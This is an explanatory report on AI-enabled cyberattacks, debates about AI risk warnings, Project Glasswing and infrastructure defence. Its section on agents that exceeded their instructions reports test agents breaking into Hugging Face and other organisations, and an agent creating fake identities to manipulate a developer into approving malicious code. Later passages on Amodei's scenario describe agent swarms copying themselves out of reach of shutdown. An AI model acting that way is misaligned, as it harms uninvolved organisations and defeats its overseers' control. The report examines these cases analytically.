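The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the warnings did more harm than good. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he accuses people who said human-level AI was close of speeding up the race they wanted to slow down. He argues that by saying language models would soon change the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich. He says they also convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. When Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that no human controls, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable systems in war, and that people will ignore the warnings when truly general AI arrives.

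Marcus thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years isn't long to prepare.

There is good evidence that warnings about superintelligent machines helped speed up the race to build them. In 2023 Sam Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. People who left OpenAI partly over safety founded Anthropic, which became another strong competitor in the race. Pinker also complains that many of the people driving the race come from the group that warned about it. Alignment research contributed too, because the technique Christiano helped invent made chatbots far easier to sell.

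Marcus's claim that the technology was oversold has held up less well. In summer 2025 he listed the faults of language models and thought it laughable to expect anyone to fix them all within three years. He saw no evidence that the models could outcompete human scientists at anything except menial work, and was "hard-pressed" to find any field in which they worked without human intervention. Both statements are now out of date, given the Riemann hypothesis and the freelance projects. Marcus may still be right that some of the faults will remain in 2028, as his list also included inventing facts and lacking a stable model of the world.

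If the warnings about ability were largely accurate, they weren't hype. But that doesn't clear the people who gave them of blame, because an accurate warning can start a race at least as well as an exaggerated one. The warnings haven't deterred investors. Anthropic had told regulators that its products might pose existential risks, but its shares still rose 17% above the offer price when they began trading on 19 November 2026.

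Nobody knows how much slower progress would have been if the people worried about superintelligent machines had kept quiet. Researchers at Google, which had obvious commercial reasons to improve its software, invented the kind of neural network that made today's models possible, and ChatGPT's success would have attracted money anyway. The warnings probably brought the race forward, perhaps by years, but it's hard to believe that there would have been no race without them.

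Whether the warnings were worth an earlier race depends on what people did with the time they had. In a discussion of *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that most people who wanted to slow AI down were hoping to gain time for technical work on alignment, which accumulates in a way that political gains often don't. The commenter doubted that even a hundred years of such work would be enough.

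## Cyberattacks carried out by or with AI

Some of the things people feared from intelligent machines and from cyber war have now happened together in the same attacks. Criminals and governments use AI to break into computers, and AI agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack. These two kinds of attack need different responses, because police can arrest a gang and diplomats can threaten a government, but neither arrests nor threats would stop an agent from exceeding its instructions.

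### People who attack with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude against 30 companies and government agencies. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first known large campaign in which people did very little of the work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks that the company interrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, thieves took data belonging to about 200 organisations from a software supplier in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* reports that people's role was mostly to choose the targets and review the results.

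Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI but not of how often they do it. The company also sees only what people do with its own models. A gang that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. CNAS is more alarmed by such attacks, which might go undetected, than by the one Anthropic caught.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, a free tool that its developer had built for testing security. It connects existing AI models to hacking programs. The operator names a target, and the software works out how to reach it. According to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarises a Washington Post article, hackers used ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but anyone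 who already had a copy could keep using it.

The best long-run figures come from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, which tracks cases of criminals locking or stealing an organisation's data and demanding money. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times analysis, reports about 1,500 of these extortion cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025. There were about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026.

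That is a rate of 10,000 a year, or 41% more than in 2025. But the number had already grown by an average of about 36% a year since 2020, and criminals had no useful chatbots for the first two of those years. If AI has made extortion more common, the effect on the total is fairly small. The number of active gangs rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025, so most of the growth came from new gangs rather than busier ones. AI may have helped some of them start, since it lets people with little skill do what used to take a team, but we can't tell from the counts whether it did.

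Charl van der Walt, who leads Orange's security research, says that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. In November 2026 David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, reported a possible later exception. He said that more than 30 AI agents had got past a company's defences, stolen its data and locked its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* (2026) notes that nobody has verified the incident. Even if Kennedy's account is accurate, people sent the agents to attack the company.

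Automated attacks are also much older than today's AI. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, Hutchins (2026) points out that in 1988 a Cornell student released a self-spreading program. Hutchins himself stopped another, the WannaCry ransomware, in 2017. He argues that companies selling AI defences exaggerate how new the problem is, and that the measures that stop even the fastest attacks don't require AI.

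Hutchins is right about speed, but unlike those older programs, an AI agent can also try another method when one fails. WannaCry could only repeat the method its makers gave it, so it could not break into computers whose owners had patched the flaw it used. A single patch is less reliable against an agent, though each one still removes a way in.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes a campaign in 2025 and 2026 against Mexican government bodies, including a utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude, on its own, identified a system connected to the utility's water equipment as a potentially critical target. The attackers tried to reach that equipment from the office network and failed. Dragos, the security company that studied the attack, found that the models made known methods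 much faster but produced no new ways of attacking industrial machinery. Getting into a utility's office computers evidently doesn't guarantee control of its pumps, though one failed attempt is weak evidence of how the next will go.

Most criminals have simpler uses for AI. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords, and CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on one if AI wrote it. Hutchins told the Financial Times that attackers won't pay to develop a rare method when phishing gets them in for free. He made an exception for China, Russia and the United States, which build up tools for later use. Outsiders see only the tools those countries have used, so the attacks on record probably understate what the most capable states could do.

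### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI safety test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* lists similar incidents. Claude got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's security tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute documented an agent that created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code.

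Some experts think "rogue AI" is the wrong description of the July break-in. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne calls it negligence. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, so he has no obvious grudge against the company.

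Misra's explanation makes the incident less mysterious but isn't very reassuring. If OpenAI's training did reward the behaviour that led to an attack on another company, the training failed in the way that people who worry about superintelligence expect. This doesn't show that the agents wanted power or resented their makers, but people can consider the problem serious without believing that they did.

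The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened while the companies were testing how well their agents could hack. The tests were a precaution prompted by worry about AI cyberattacks, but they did harm, as the American swine flu vaccination did in 1976. This time the harm was small, and the companies found a fault in their agents before building more capable ones. But the organisations the agents broke into had not agreed to take part.

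A safer test would start by listing what an agent can reach, what it can change, and what would show that one of the tester's assumptions was wrong. Down To Earth's article recommends asking these questions in advance, because most testers find a failure, repair it and then look for the next. Listing them takes little effort and would help even if no agent misbehaved again, since people also misuse access they should never have had.

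### Amodei's warning and Lee's reply

Anthropic's chief executive drew the most alarming conclusion from the July break-in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) granted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the low end of that range would be about twenty times what NotPetya cost.

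Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, explains in Gulf News why such a swarm might be hard to stop. The company that made the agents could normally switch them off, but not if they had copied themselves onto computers elsewhere, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls Amodei's scenario "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

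Amodei warns that, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet. He doesn't predict that one will do so, or estimate how likely a swarm is to be both faulty and loose. The quiet autumn of 2026 is no evidence against him, because it came before that period. A quiet 2027 wouldn't refute him either, because he could reply that the companies had kept their agents under control. Testers could check the claim about ability by releasing agents into a sealed copy of a large network, although the July break-in is a good reason to worry that the seal might fail.

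Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told the Financial Times that talk of AI acting entirely by itself can distract people from the attacks already taking place. He agrees with Amodei that people will die, but he expects human attackers to cause the deaths by using AI against industrial equipment.

In 2017 hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Lee, the attack could have caused a major accident if the malware hadn't unexpectedly shut the plant down. He also thinks Russian groups could feed a model what they have learned from years of attacks, including those on Ukraine's power grid, and use the model to attack on a larger scale.

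Lee's forecast also describes something that hasn't happened, since no attack on industrial equipment is known to have killed anyone. But it assumes less than Amodei's. The attackers, the equipment and the motive already exist, and AI only has to make the attackers faster. Amodei's forecast also assumes agents that are much more capable than those of July, and that escape and keep operating without anybody's help. So far there have been thousands of extortion cases a year and only a handful of incidents with stray agents, so Lee is more likely to be right about the next serious attack. That record is much less useful for predicting what agents will do in two years, because they are improving quickly.

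Lee's claim about distraction is weaker than his forecast. When the Financial Times asked whether infrastructure could be defended and the fight won, he said both were possible but wouldn't happen. Talk of swarms can't be the main reason, because owners of power stations and water works had neglected their security for decades before such talk began, and two decades of warnings about enemy states didn't change that.

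Amodei's remedies would also require little of a water company's resources. He wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian ones. These would take some of legislators' and security experts' time, but that matters to Lee's argument only if they would otherwise have spent it on water.

A difficulty for Amodei is that slowing the best AI companies doesn't stop a gang that already has a good enough model. But better security for ordinary computers helps against both dangers, because a swarm can hijack only computers with weaknesses it can use.

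Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a disaster that combines elements of Lee's and Amodei's scenarios. His reasonable worst case is a "turbo" version of WannaCry or NotPetya, in which someone launches an attack with the help of AI and then loses control of it. The attack would probably not be fully automatic. Ambulances would have to turn back, schools couldn't pay their bills and shops couldn't take payments. This seems the most believable of the large scenarios, since NotPetya spread far beyond its target without AI.

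Entrepreneur reports, citing Axios, that executives at several AI companies are privately planning for the backlash after a disaster of this kind, which many insiders expect within six to twelve months. Much of the planning concerns educating Congress, which may be sensible for the companies but wouldn't restore water service after an attack.

The fear of rogue agents can also lead people to blame the wrong cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator had outages. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin was 98% certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the outages to a shortage of network capacity, a software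 bug and the installation of a router.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. Amodei later wrote that the model showed how such systems could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

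This is a clear case of preparation, because Anthropic acted on a danger that it had found in its own tests and that no criminal had yet exploited. It will work only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found, fix them, and get the fixes onto people's computers before somebody else has a similar model.

AI tools have found many software flaws, but repairs have been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded repair.

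The 4% may be too harsh a measure. Maintainers can repair a flaw without anybody updating the list, and 217 repairs could be very valuable if they fixed the worst flaws in the most widely used software. The year-2000 repairs also did most of their good in a small number of critical systems. But a report protects nobody until someone repairs the flaw, and many maintainers are volunteers who can't work faster just because a machine has sent them more reports.

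Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If so, Anthropic's restriction on access to the model was more useful than the Glasswing programme, because the restriction kept the model's most unusual ability away from criminals, while Glasswing's members were using it to find flaws, which other models might have done nearly as well.

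The head start was short. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In August, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Some had gone unnoticed for more than ten years.

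None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September account involved a Mythos-class model. This could be because the restriction and the later safeguards worked, or because criminals were doing well enough with cheaper models and phishing, so it is only mild evidence for either explanation.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws, which need urgent repair, also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. A better test of Glasswing would be whether its members' software suffered fewer attacks than similar software outside the programme.

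CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* gives the usual reason for pessimism, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. This is true of the first break-in but less true of the steps after it. After breaking in, the intruders at the Mexican utility still had to get into the water equipment.

Time is a bigger problem for infrastructure. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit* that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, whereas infrastructure companies take months to discover an attack and recover from it. His company sells security to them, but few people dispute that infrastructure companies are slow. A power company can't restart a turbine every time a supplier issues an update, and it has to check that the update won't stop the turbine working.

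Repairing software in a hurry is also risky. American officials have linked rushed updates to several recent outages, including one on an internal network at the National Security Agency, Adevărul reports. A company that can't install a repair quickly and safely may do better to separate the vulnerable machine from the rest of its network, which Simonovich also recommends.

### The supermarket freezers

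The hackers who heated the freezers in French supermarkets in October 2026 did not need AI, because the refrigeration controllers were old, no longer received updates, and were connected directly to the internet with their default passwords. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports a second wave of suspected attacks in several European countries in November.

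Anybody could have prevented the first break-in to a freezer controller by changing its password or disconnecting it from the internet. The same fix would stop an AI agent trying factory passwords on a million devices, or a foreign state trying to spoil a country's food. The wind and solar farms attacked in Poland the previous winter had the same fault. Shopkeepers can therefore protect their freezers without deciding whether they are more afraid of vandals, Russia or a swarm of AI agents, but many probably don't know that the freezers are on the internet.

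Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the freezers as a warning in its annual report in November 2026. The agency considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malicious software will feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments normally use that phrase for a probability of 80% to 90%. This forecast is much better than the old warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor because it has a date and an approximate probability. It is also much more modest, since even a failed attack would count, and the attempt on the Mexican utility already came close to fitting the description.

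In *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Poireault (2026) reports that Richard Horne, who runs the centre, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for far too long and that attackers can now find on a vast scale. Horne doesn't think AI has created new ways to attack Britain. He lists obsolete systems that owners keep for one more year and upgrades they postpone to save money. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes an earlier version of the forecast, in which Horne expected attackers to use AI against "known vulnerabilities" in old technology. Much of the work Horne wants is ordinary maintenance, because known weaknesses can usually be fixed with known remedies.

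British spending is a small test of whether fear of runaway AI agents crowds out ordinary cyber defence. In autumn 2026 the government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre to track vulnerabilities, and £24 million to protect public bodies. It also committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, and another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which works on both AI agents and criminal misuse. Ordinary cyber defence received almost four times as much as the unit for uncontrolled agents. Alarm about AI may even have helped raise the money for cyber defence, since the announcements were about AI.

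The £40 million could instead go towards the 75% discount that the government is offering small businesses on Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic precautions such as changing default passwords and installing updates. The discount is worth roughly £240 to £375 to each business, so the money would cover more than 100,000 of them. If a runaway swarm would cost Britain £10 billion, the new unit would pay for itself by cutting the chance of one by 0.4 percentage points. It might well do that, but the discount's results would be easier to check, because the government could find out within a year whether 100,000 businesses had changed their passwords.
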